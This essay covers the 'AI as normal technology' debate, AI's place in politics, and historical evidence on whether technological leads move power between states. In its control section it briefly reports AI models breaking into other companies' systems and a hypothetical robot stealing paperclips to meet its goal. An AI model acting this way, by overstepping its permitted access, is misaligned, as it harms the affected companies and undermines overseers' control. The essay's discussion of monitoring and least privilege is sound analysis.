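Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and because they expect its effects to arrive slowly, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. Such technologies keep improving and raise productivity across many industries. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

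AI spreads in stages, starting with methods such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn these methods into applications for particular jobs, workers and firms adopt the applications, and eventually organisations rebuild themselves around them. A better model speeds up only the first stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published in the pair's newsletter, Narayanan says that the rebuilding takes decades and has barely begun even in software, where people took up AI early. Electricity took about forty years to transform factories, because owners gained little until they had redesigned the whole building around the assembly line.

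Errors are one cause of delay. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones a doctor had already noticed. Practice is also riskier outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took their developers over twenty years, since a mistake on a public road may kill someone. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to learn separately how to use the tools.

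Narayanan and Kapoor have a different argument for why people can keep control of AI. They argue that what matters is power over the environment, which people have always gained through tools, and not whether machines overtake people on a single scale of intelligence. They therefore compare an AI system working alone with people working with AI, and they think the people can keep up at most tasks. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

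If that is right, ordinary engineering can keep AI in check. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and fit it with circuit breakers that stop it if something goes wrong. They can also give it access only to what its task requires, a security rule called "least privilege". Regulators can punish companies that skip these steps, as they eventually did with unsafe steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and headed for closure. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went worse, because harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

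The essay is about economies and risks, so applying it to politics takes a further step. If AI affects one industry after another over several decades, the people who lose out will not all lose at the same time. Translators may be angry in one decade and lorry drivers in another, and existing parties can respond to each group in turn. This is the best reason to think that politics will never be organised around AI as it was around capital.

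But slow change can also cause bitter conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, the most important dangers are inequality, job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power. Steam was a normal technology too, and they mention that the Industrial Revolution produced socialism. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk made a similar objection to Narayanan, that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan answered that people should take it seriously and that they have decades to shape it. An issue that takes decades to develop can still become central to politics, as ownership did.

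### How the argument has held up in 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor told readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, not to change their minds whenever a company released a new model. Their claim is about AI's effects on society, not what models can do, so they argued that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether readers agreed with them. This position is consistent, but it leaves their opponents with little evidence to cite until the effects arrive. However, some of their supporting claims are about what models can do, and events in 2026 tested those.

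A proof announced on 20 November makes it hard to maintain Narayanan's claim, in his July keynote, that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great leaps in which a scientist connects apparently unrelated fields. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prized the problem because solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In a letter that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in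 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right starting point and that Claude then far outpaced him.

Narayanan's fallback argument is that AI can do well at mathematics because a computer can check a proof. He and Kapoor have long said that AI does best where success is easy to verify, and they do not think this ability carries over to work that needs judgement. Understanding AI leaves the question open, and describes a possible future in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, replied that the methods should work on anything one can definitely test, which "unfortunately" includes making AI better at making AI.

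Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis on "recursive self-improvement". In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was arguing that even if a company achieved it within a year, it would not suddenly put everyone out of work. A new cancer drug, for example, would still need clinical trials with thousands of patients over ten to fifteen years. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early warnings of self-improvement. It reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their published findings on this as early evidence from two case studies, so the result may not hold for the next few models.

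The record on control is worse for this view. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay, described a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and steals them, and said that such behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". When AI models broke into other companies' systems in 2026, their developers responded, but not immediately. A defender could fairly say that the developers had neglected least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the access it needs, and that ordinary precautions would have worked. But the companies best placed to apply those precautions did not, which suggests that hospitals and town councils may not either.

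The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adapt. They still oppose trying to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands as governments have done with nuclear weapons. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are well known and rivals catch up within months. To restrict AI this way, governments would have to control more and more of what people may publish and release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend on resilience, for example by finding security holes in hospitals and power grids before attackers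 do, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They admit that the US government is bad at the legislating, funding and coordinating that resilience needs. If it does not improve, they expect it to resort to harsher and less effective measures. So even on their account, whether AI stays an ordinary issue depends on how well the government does this work.

The most direct rebuttal, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses, including that AI will be adopted slowly and that controlling it will be sufficient. It comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Much of the disagreement is over whether AI has to work through human organisations. A new firm run by AI systems from the start would have no old habits to change, and could take customers from firms that did. Narayanan does not rule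 this out, but he calls a world where AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI behaves well, and wants laws to prevent it. His forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on winning a political fight over AI, which he expects to be hard.

### Electricity, computers and the bomb

Historical evidence supports the sceptics better than laboratory evidence does. Electricity changed almost everything about daily life, but people fought over who should own the power stations, which was part of an older question about public and private ownership. Lenin declared in 1920 that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt attacked the private utility companies, and his administration created the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933. Britain's Labour government nationalised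 the electricity supply after the Second World War, and Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives privatised it around 1990. No party formed to support or oppose electricity itself, because nearly every household wanted a cheap connection.

Computers raised political questions of their own, but most stayed minor. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes later removed most of the restrictions. In Sweden, the Pirate Party, which wanted to loosen copyright law and protect privacy online, won 7% of the vote in the 2009 European election but lost its seats five years later. Larger parties could adopt whichever of its policies their voters cared about.

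Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to the view that a technology must either reorganise politics or fade. They shaped relations between the great powers for more than four decades, through crises, alliances and treaties, so they meet the power test and the conflict test. They also threatened everyone's life. Yet parties did not divide over them as they had over capital. Britain's Labour Party voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1960 and reversed the decision a year later. The French Communists and Socialists opposed Charles de Gaulle's bomb but accepted it in the late 1970s. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states two years later.

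A nuclear war would have killed rich and poor alike. Nuclear weapons employed few people and did not transfer income from one group to another. Citizens who disagreed about the weapons kept the same jobs and neighbours, and nothing in their daily lives kept the disagreement going.

Nuclear power was different because each reactor put the risk on a particular place, and the protests at those places helped to found West Germany's Green party in 1980. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons, but to make a point about competition between states. They say that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since each country suffers from its own accidents, and that AI used in hospitals and offices is more like the power stations. They expressly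 exclude military AI, so they don't answer the military half of the case for a contest between states. Narayanan does dispute the economic half, arguing that no single milestone will give one country the rewards.

Industrial machinery became central to politics because it put millions of people on opposite sides of a wage bargain every working day for generations. They knew which side they were on, and the other side's gain was often their loss. Electricity and nuclear weapons had enormous consequences but did not divide people this way, so a technology's importance is a poor guide to whether it will. Whether AI does will depend on how many people it harms at about the same time, and on whether those people see themselves as being in the same position.

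### The stirrup and the knights

Technological determinism is the belief that a technology fixes the shape of the society that uses it. Marx famously wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Historians' most memorable dispute over the idea was about the stirrup.

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup produced feudalism in Western Europe. Without stirrups, a rider who struck an enemy with a lance risked pushing himself off his horse. With them, he could hold the lance under his arm and put the weight of a charging horse behind it. White thought the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the value of this in the early eighth century. Horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so Martel seized land from the Church and granted it to men who promised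 to fight for him on horseback. In White's account, these grants gave rise to a class of landed warriors who ruled over the peasants for centuries.

Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer, in their review *Technical Determinism* (1963), accused White of a chain of "obscure and dubious deductions from scanty evidence". Bernard Bachrach reviewed the military evidence in 1970 and found that Martel's campaigns depended heavily on foot soldiers and sieges, and that archaeologists had found stirrups in very few of the period's graves. Pictures of warriors charging with the lance under the arm become common only around the end of the eleventh century, more than three hundred years after Martel. Evidence from other societies is just as damaging to White's argument. Chinese riders had stirrups by the fourth century and steppe peoples used them for generations, but neither developed anything like the Frankish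 system of land in return for service. The Anglo-Saxons also had stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066.

White knew about the Anglo-Saxons and was a subtler writer than his critics allowed. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". What remains of his thesis is that expensive cavalry may have strengthened lords where land, law and weak central government already favoured them, which is a much weaker claim than that the stirrup caused feudalism.

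Like White's argument, the leverage theory starts from a change in whom rulers need. The stirrup dispute does not show that such arguments are false, but it suggests checking whether countries that received the same technology changed in the same way. With industrial machinery they did not, since Britain, Germany, Russia and the United States each settled the question of ownership differently.

Kapoor and colleagues accuse the heads of AI companies of determinism for saying that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They make the same charge against some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share that belief and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. They have some support from a 2021 forecast of what AI would be like up to 2026, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, he was eerily accurate about the technology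 and mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged. One forecaster's record cannot settle much, but this is what one would expect if the social effects depend on more than the technology.

### Five other candidates

Climate change is a candidate for the century's central political question. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so today's politicians are making decisions that their successors cannot easily reverse. Nearly every country also has to replace its energy system and decide who pays. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth-century average, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C.

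Ageing is the most predictable of the issues that could rival AI, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 is alive now. It affects every pension system, hospital and army. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.75 children per woman in 2024, below the roughly 2.1 needed for a stable population.

The argument that migration is the central political question rests on its existing influence over who governs democracies and how their citizens vote. Parties whose main cause is restricting migration have joined or led governments in Italy, Finland and the Netherlands, and working-class voters have left socialist parties for them. The United Nations counted 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, about twice as many as in 1990.

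War can displace every other issue within days, as Europe's socialists found in 1914. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be partly about AI, since Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but Beijing claimed the island long before it made any.

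The last candidate is democracy, whose future determines who has a say in all the other issues. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocratic governments in 2024. That share had been growing for well over a decade, and most of the growth came before AI could do anyone's job. People who accept the leverage theory will still say that AI may decide the future of democracy too.

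Migration is the strongest of these issues on the party test, and war is the strongest on the power test. But a sceptic does not need to show that any of them will be the central question. Western Europe's party systems grew out of four cleavages, and it is most natural to expect several again this century, with AI among them.

### How older disputes absorb a new one

Many disputes that seem to be about AI are part of older disputes over energy and land use. Data centres raise the price of electricity for other customers when supply is short. On the grid that serves some 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, the price paid to power stations for promising to be available rose about ninefold in the auction for 2025–26, and the grid's independent monitor attributed billions of dollars of the cost to data centres. The people who pay are angry about their bills. In Ireland, data centres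 used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and the Irish argue about them as part of a longer dispute over power supplies and where to build. Villagers who oppose a data centre on farmland complain about noise, water and traffic, much as they would about a warehouse.

Disputes over AI and automation at work follow the same pattern. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that raised their pay and limited the studios' use of AI. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024, settled their wages first and dealt with automation a few months later. Older rules, such as those on who may give legal advice or drive for hire, protect lawyers and transport workers, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that people use such rules to keep out self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In all these disputes an existing body, such as a union, a planning board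 or a regulator, handled the new problem as part of its usual work, as happened with electricity.

The reply is that AI could affect all the rival issues at once, which no earlier technology could do. After the Riemann proof, Alexander Wang of Meta said that models would soon automate AI research and massively speed up research in biology, weapons and economics (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). If he is right, climate policy would depend on how much power AI used and on whatever energy technology it invented. Robots could care for the old and pick the fruit that migrants now pick, which would weaken the economic case for admitting migrants. Generals would plan around AI weapons. Wang sells AI and has reason to talk it up, but the argument does not depend on him, because none of the other issues could affect the rest as much.

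There are two arguments for the view that AI will be one issue among many. The first is that its full effect will be slow, as Kishtainy thinks steam's was. In *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) he cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests for a runaway economy, most of which are far from being met, and adds that AI would first have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. Better robots could quickly weaken that argument. The second is that a technology can change every political issue without becoming one itself. Electricity changed war, farming, medicine and the layout of cities. Artificial fertiliser made it possible to feed billions more people, but hardly anyone has ever voted on it. People fight over what they gain and lose, and may never connect those changes to the technology that caused them.

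One way to tell whether a dispute is about AI itself is to see whether money settles it. If a town stops opposing a data centre once the company pays for new power lines and everyone's bills fall, the dispute was about prices. If people still object because they oppose what the building will be used for, the dispute is about AI. The same is true when a union refuses to let AI systems in, whatever pay rise or pension it is offered.

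Another test is whether AI changes allegiances. If AI is absorbed into existing politics, people will take their view of it from the party they already support for other reasons. If it became central, some would leave their party over AI and then change their opinions on tax or immigration to match their new allies. Similarly, some governments would give up something they had long wanted, such as a trade deal or a territorial claim, for an advantage or a promise on AI. Trump's decision to allow chip sales to China for a quarter of the revenue is evidence against this, because it put money ahead of a possible advantage in AI.

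In April 2025 Trump ordered US officials to identify places where coal plants could supply AI data centres. He had championed coal since his first campaign, so AI gave him a new argument for a position he already held. Better evidence that AI is reshaping older disputes would be people changing sides because of it, such as environmentalists who accepted coal because they feared losing an AI race, or mining towns that turned down a new plant because of what it would power.

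## Whether technological leads have moved power between states

People who expect a race between states and people who expect AI to spread slowly both cite industrial history. They agree that machinery changed which states were powerful, but disagree about how long the change took and whether power went to the country that pioneered the new machines or the one that used them most.

### How far industry moved

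The best-known figures come from the Swiss economic historian Paul Bairoch, who in 1982 estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, including handicrafts, since 1750. The historian Paul Kennedy made them famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), and textbooks such as Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* still print them.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
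|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India (with what is now Pakistan) | 24.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| United States | 0.1 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |

Bairoch estimated that in 1750 China and India together made 57% of the world's manufactures, mostly by hand. By 1913 they made 5%, and the United States alone made nearly a third. He also estimated output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. Between 1750 and 1913 Britain rose from 10 to 115, the United States from 4 to 126 and Germany from 8 to 85, while China fell from 8 to 3 and India from 7 to 2. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* describes these data as "far from perfect" but sound on the basic trends.

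Nobody measured the world's output in 1750, so the early figures are educated guesses, and their decimal places are misleading. Even for 1913, when governments did collect statistics, the estimates differ. A series in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* gives Germany 17.7% of world industrial production and Britain 14.0%. Bairoch's series also puts Germany ahead, but by about one percentage point rather than nearly four.

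In India, the effect of machines is hard to separate from other causes. India's share of world manufacturing output had already fallen from a quarter to under a fifth by 1800, which Clingingsmith and Williamson (2004), in *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule*, think was too early for British factories to be the main cause. They blame the collapse of the Mughal empire, arguing that war and extortionate taxes reduced harvests and made grain more expensive. Spinners and weavers then needed higher wages to eat, and Indian cloth lost customers abroad. Indian textiles fell from about 38% of the West African trade in the 1730s to 22% in the 1780s. British factory cloth took most of India's home market after 1810. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, also find that India's industrial output shrank in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

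The evidence for this is thin. One scholar compared a surveyor's records of part of Bihar from 1809 to 1813 with the 1901 census and found that spinners had fallen from 82% of industrial workers to 15%. Still, by Bairoch's estimates, India lost more than nine tenths of its share of world manufacturing between 1800 and 1913, and the largest gains went to countries that adopted the new machines. His numbers could be wrong by several points in any year without changing that.

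### From factories to military power

Kennedy argued that economic growth leads to military power. Economies grow at different rates, partly because new techniques and ways of organising work benefit some societies more than others. A state that grows faster can tax and borrow more, and so buy more ships and guns. Its advantage is greatest in a long war, when each side has to replace what it has lost. Success also brings bases and allies to defend, and a state that spends too much on defending them neglects the investment that made it strong.

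The First World War fits this chain fairly well. In 1913 Germany and Austria-Hungary together had about 19% of world manufacturing, while Britain, France and the United States together had about 52%. Germany lost, though it held out for four years and defeated Russia.

Even so, industrial output is a poor guide to what a state can do at a given moment. In 1830 China manufactured about three times as much as Britain, by Bairoch's estimates, yet a British expedition defeated it in the war of 1839 to 1842 with the help of iron steamships that could travel up Chinese rivers. Britain's output per person was four times as high, and its industry could produce weapons that China's could not. In 1914 the United States was the world's largest manufacturer but had little influence on the crisis in Europe. Kennedy himself warned that countries with almost identical industrial output could differ greatly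 in power because of their internal cohesion, location, diplomacy and ability to mobilise their resources.

### Two accounts of how technology makes a state rich

Kennedy's chain starts from economic growth and doesn't explain how a technology produces it. Political scientists usually explain this with the leading-sector account. A breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, and the country that gets there first sells to the world before others can copy it. The profits pay for more research, and often for a navy. When rivals catch up, the profits shrink, and the next breakthrough gives another country a chance to lead. In a summary in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner traced dominance to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

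Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this view gives pioneers too much credit. His doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argue that a general-purpose technology makes a country richer when many industries use it. This takes decades because each industry has to adapt the technology and change its own methods. Ding therefore expects the country that spreads the technology furthest to gain most. To do that, a country needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones, and it needs schools, professional societies and common standards that connect those engineers with firms.

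The two accounts can be tested against each other because they differ on when the gains arrive, whether they come from inventing or adopting, and whether they are concentrated in a few industries or spread across many. Ding compared them in three cases.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Britain's cotton output soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, and by 1830 cotton goods were about half of all British exports. Although this makes cotton the obvious leading sector for Britain's rise, Ding finds that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in the country's productivity and output per person, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

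Ding's preferred example is iron. In the 1780s Henry Cort developed puddling, a process that made wrought iron cheap and plentiful. Iron goods were never a large share of exports and did not earn large monopoly profits. In *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), an interview with Stanford University's institute for AI, Ding said that the real effect on growth began only around 1815, after cheap iron had encouraged precision machining and manufacturers had adopted iron machinery in one industry after another. Many of the people who built and repaired those machines learned the science behind them at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

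Bairoch's figures are consistent with a slow start. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.3% in 1800 to 9.5% in 1830 and 19.9% in 1860, so most of the gain came two or three generations after the first cotton machines. France was at least Britain's equal in science and produced some of the important inventions. Claude Berthollet, a chemist in Paris, discovered how to bleach cloth with chlorine in the 1780s, and British textile firms used the method heavily.

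Cotton still matters more than its share of growth suggests. It paid for imports, and Britain outcompeted India in the trade, which helped to impoverish a country Britain ruled. Any explanation of power between states therefore has to include cotton, even if it is a minor part of explaining national income.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

The second case is the most useful one for AI because the country with the best science did not become the leading economy. By 1914 German companies made about 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, and chemists widely admired their laboratories. But the United States overtook Britain and pulled far ahead of Germany, with 32% of world manufacturing in 1913 against Germany's 15%. On the leading-sector account, Germany should have become the world's leading economy.

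Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts. If every part of a rifle or sewing machine is made to a standard size, workers can assemble it without filing each piece to fit. Britain, France and Germany all had very advanced machine tools, but American firms used them in far more industries. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded a university in every state to teach the "mechanic arts", and professional associations spread good practice between trades. In Ding's account, Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory and kept them at a distance from industry.

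Electricity also spread slowly. Inventors had a practical dynamo, a machine that turns motion into current, by 1871, but in 1899 electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The big jump in factory productivity came in the 1920s, about five decades after the dynamo. Electricity therefore cannot explain why the United States had overtaken Britain by 1914, which is why Ding relies on machine tools, an older technology. A critic could fairly say that he chose, with hindsight, the technology whose timing suited his theory.

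Other historical work challenges both accounts. Broadberry and Burhop (2007) found that British and German manufacturing workers were about equally productive between 1871 and 1938. Germany passed Britain in total output largely because it had more people, about 67 million against 46 million in 1913. Broadberry (1998) argued that the United States and Germany overtook Britain in output per worker mainly by moving people out of farming and doing better in services, since American factory workers had already been about twice as productive as British ones for decades. British officials noticed the American lead in manufacturing early, and in 1854 a committee toured American workshops and bought machines there for the government's rifle factory at Enfield.

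This weakens the claim that the spread of machine tools after 1870 moved the lead from one country to another. Ding could reply that the spread of interchangeable manufacture is pushed back by a generation but is no less important. The United States also had coal, oil, farmland, a huge home market and millions of immigrants, which no training policy could have given Britain.

Germany's chemical lead also had military value that national income does not show. In 1913, chemists at BASF began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When the British navy cut off imports of Chilean nitrate the next year, Germany came to depend on the new process to make explosives. It could not have fought until 1918 without it.

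### Japan, 1960 to 2000

In the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors and led in televisions, video recorders and many other products. On the leading-sector account, the United States should have lost its place as the leading power, but it did not. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, discusses the case at length. Two contributors, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, consider it strong support for Ding, because the leading-sector account predicted a change that did not happen.

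Ding's explanation is that American firms of every kind adopted computers, and American universities trained more people who could program them. Japan made excellent hardware, but its shops, banks and offices computerised more slowly. American productivity grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s and nearly 3% a year over the following decade, while Japan stagnated.

David Kang, another contributor, doubts that computers had much to do with it. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. Its politicians also failed to carry out reforms. Kang calculates that Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019, and that at 3% it would have been worth about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion. Most economists would add the collapse of Japanese share and land prices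 after 1990, which left banks with bad loans for a decade.

Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since in the first half of the 1990s its income per person reached about 85% of America's and its total output 71%. But those two figures use different kinds of prices. Japan had about half as many people, so 85% of American income per person gives an economy only a little over 40% as large. The 71% is at market exchange rates, when the yen was exceptionally strong. Kang's argument about Japan is therefore stronger, and the same problem affects Ding's point that China's economy is only about 65% the size of America's, less than Japan's at its peak. That figure is also at market exchange rates, and after adjusting for what money buys in each country, China's economy is already larger than America's.

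### A wider test, and what the critics say

Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and Ding chose them for their importance, not at random. He therefore added a statistical analysis of many countries to test whether those with better training in software engineering also used computers more widely. Wei and Solingen value this analysis as a check on whether the theory holds outside the great powers. However, it tests only the link from skills to adoption. A country can computerise thoroughly and remain weak, as Denmark and Singapore have, so the claim that adoption moves power between states still rests on the three cases.

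Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but finds Ding's theory hard to use because nobody can say in advance which inventions will become general-purpose. If batteries and solar panels mattered more than AI, a government would need different engineers. He adds that if leadership starts to pass between states decades before anyone notices, no politician has a reason to act in time. Ding replies that researchers can estimate early whether a technology will be general-purpose by counting the fields of invention whose patents mention it. He also thinks governments can learn from his findings what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would join the American pool of AI engineers.

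Wei and Solingen ask Ding why some governments block a useful technology, and give the example of the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy. Ding admits that he does not fully explain this, but suggests that part of the answer is lobbying. A policy that helps one industry creates a few winners who will lobby for it, while a policy that trains engineers for the whole economy has no such group lobbying for it. This would make governments favour leading sectors even if Ding is right that they matter less.

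Another critic, the historian Victor Seow, asks how a state can know whether a technology has spread. Officials want to report success, and a system that looks complete to the central government may be patchy or broken locally. His question applies to the adoption targets in China's AI Plus policy.

### What the two accounts imply for AI

| | If leading sectors decide | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
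| When power shifts | Within years, while the pioneer's lead lasts | Perhaps four decades after the breakthrough |
| Who gains | The country with the best models and chips | The country whose ordinary firms use AI best |
| Where growth appears | First in the AI industry itself | Across most industries |
| What governments should do | Protect secrets, restrict exports, fund top laboratories | Train engineers, set standards, help small firms adopt |

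The American chip controls, which the race argument helped to justify, follow the middle column, as did most Chinese policy in 2022. In a Stanford interview that year, Ding argued that both governments were preoccupied with breakthroughs. Since the main advances in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, came in the 2010s, he thought the effect on national productivity might not show until the 2050s. In his book he judged the United States better placed to train people to use AI across the economy. China has since changed course with AI Plus, a diffusion policy of the kind he recommended, though it still subsidises chips.

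Ding's theory concerns economic strength, so it leaves out power that comes directly from weapons. A state might use AI to break into a rival's networks long before its own hospitals or builders learned to use it. Even with weapons, adoption has often mattered more than invention. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but in 1940 Germany beat France and Britain with fewer tanks because it concentrated them in armoured divisions and linked them by radio.

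### Models, chips and users

As of December 2026, American companies have the strongest public models, and Chinese ones are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of the year that Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. The real gap may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. Even so, this lead is very short compared with industrial ones such as that of German firms, which dominated synthetic dyes for about forty years.

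China also leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, and American ones for just under 16%. Open models weaken the leading-sector account, because a company that gives its product away earns no monopoly profit and its rivals can use the product too. A firm in Brazil or Kenya can also adopt AI without waiting for its own country to build a model.

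Chips fit the leading-sector account much better. Nvidia made more than $100 billion in profit in the financial year to January 2026, as the account predicts for a pioneer with a near-monopoly. That is less than half of one per cent of US national income, so the profit alone will not decide which country is richer. Computing power matters more, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%.

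Unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, AI uses computing power every time somebody runs it. Once an American engineer had shown a foreign factory how to make interchangeable parts, the factory needed nothing more from the United States. But a country short of chips has trouble both training AI models and spreading them through its economy. The export controls may therefore slow China's adoption as well as its research, which gives them some value even on Ding's account, although he thinks American officials worry too much about leaks.

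Countries' rankings in AI adoption do not match their skill at inventing it. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, compared with 61% in Singapore, 28% in the United States, which came 24th, and about 16% in China. But Microsoft started from the use of its own products, which are less common in China, and a Chinese government agency counted 515 million users by June 2025, more than a third of the population. These estimates leave open Seow's question about who measures uptake, and why.

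Surveys of firms come closer to the evidence Ding's theory requires. In 2018 only 3% of American firms were adopting AI, according to the Census Bureau. By the end of 2025 about 18% reported using it, though the bureau had changed its questions in between. In the European Union 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and in Denmark 42% did. The higher European figure does not show that Europe is ahead, because the American survey includes the smallest firms, which adopt less. In both places, adoption has moved much faster than it did with electric motors, which still powered very little of American industry 28 years after the dynamo.

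However, a firm that has bought a few chatbot subscriptions counts as a user in such surveys. In Ding's cases, the gains came when firms reorganised their work around a technology, and no survey yet measures that reorganisation well.

### If AI can do the engineers' work

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and could make "its own self-replication into the crucial driver of diffusion". That possibility could undermine Ding's theory. It is the most important question his critics raised, but he does not address it in his reply.

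Diffusion took decades in the past largely because people with the right skills were scarce. A country that wanted more mechanical engineers had to found colleges, then wait for students to graduate and learn an industry. If an AI system can do an engineer's job, a country can have more engineers as soon as it has the chips to run more copies. The same system could study a factory, design improvements and write the software for them. If it could also do AI research, it could make itself a better engineer. Ding's condition for success, a wide base of skill, would then depend on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, so the leading-sector and diffusion accounts would both predict that the United States would win.

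Construction was a bottleneck as well as skills. Electric motors raised productivity only in rebuilt factories, and AI engineers would still need people to build what they design. A country that leads in AI models also might not keep the benefits to itself. If American companies sell their best systems abroad, or Chinese companies publish equivalents a few months later, every country gets AI engineers at about the same time. To break the pattern in its favour, a state would have to withhold its best AI from other countries and use it at home before they could build their own.

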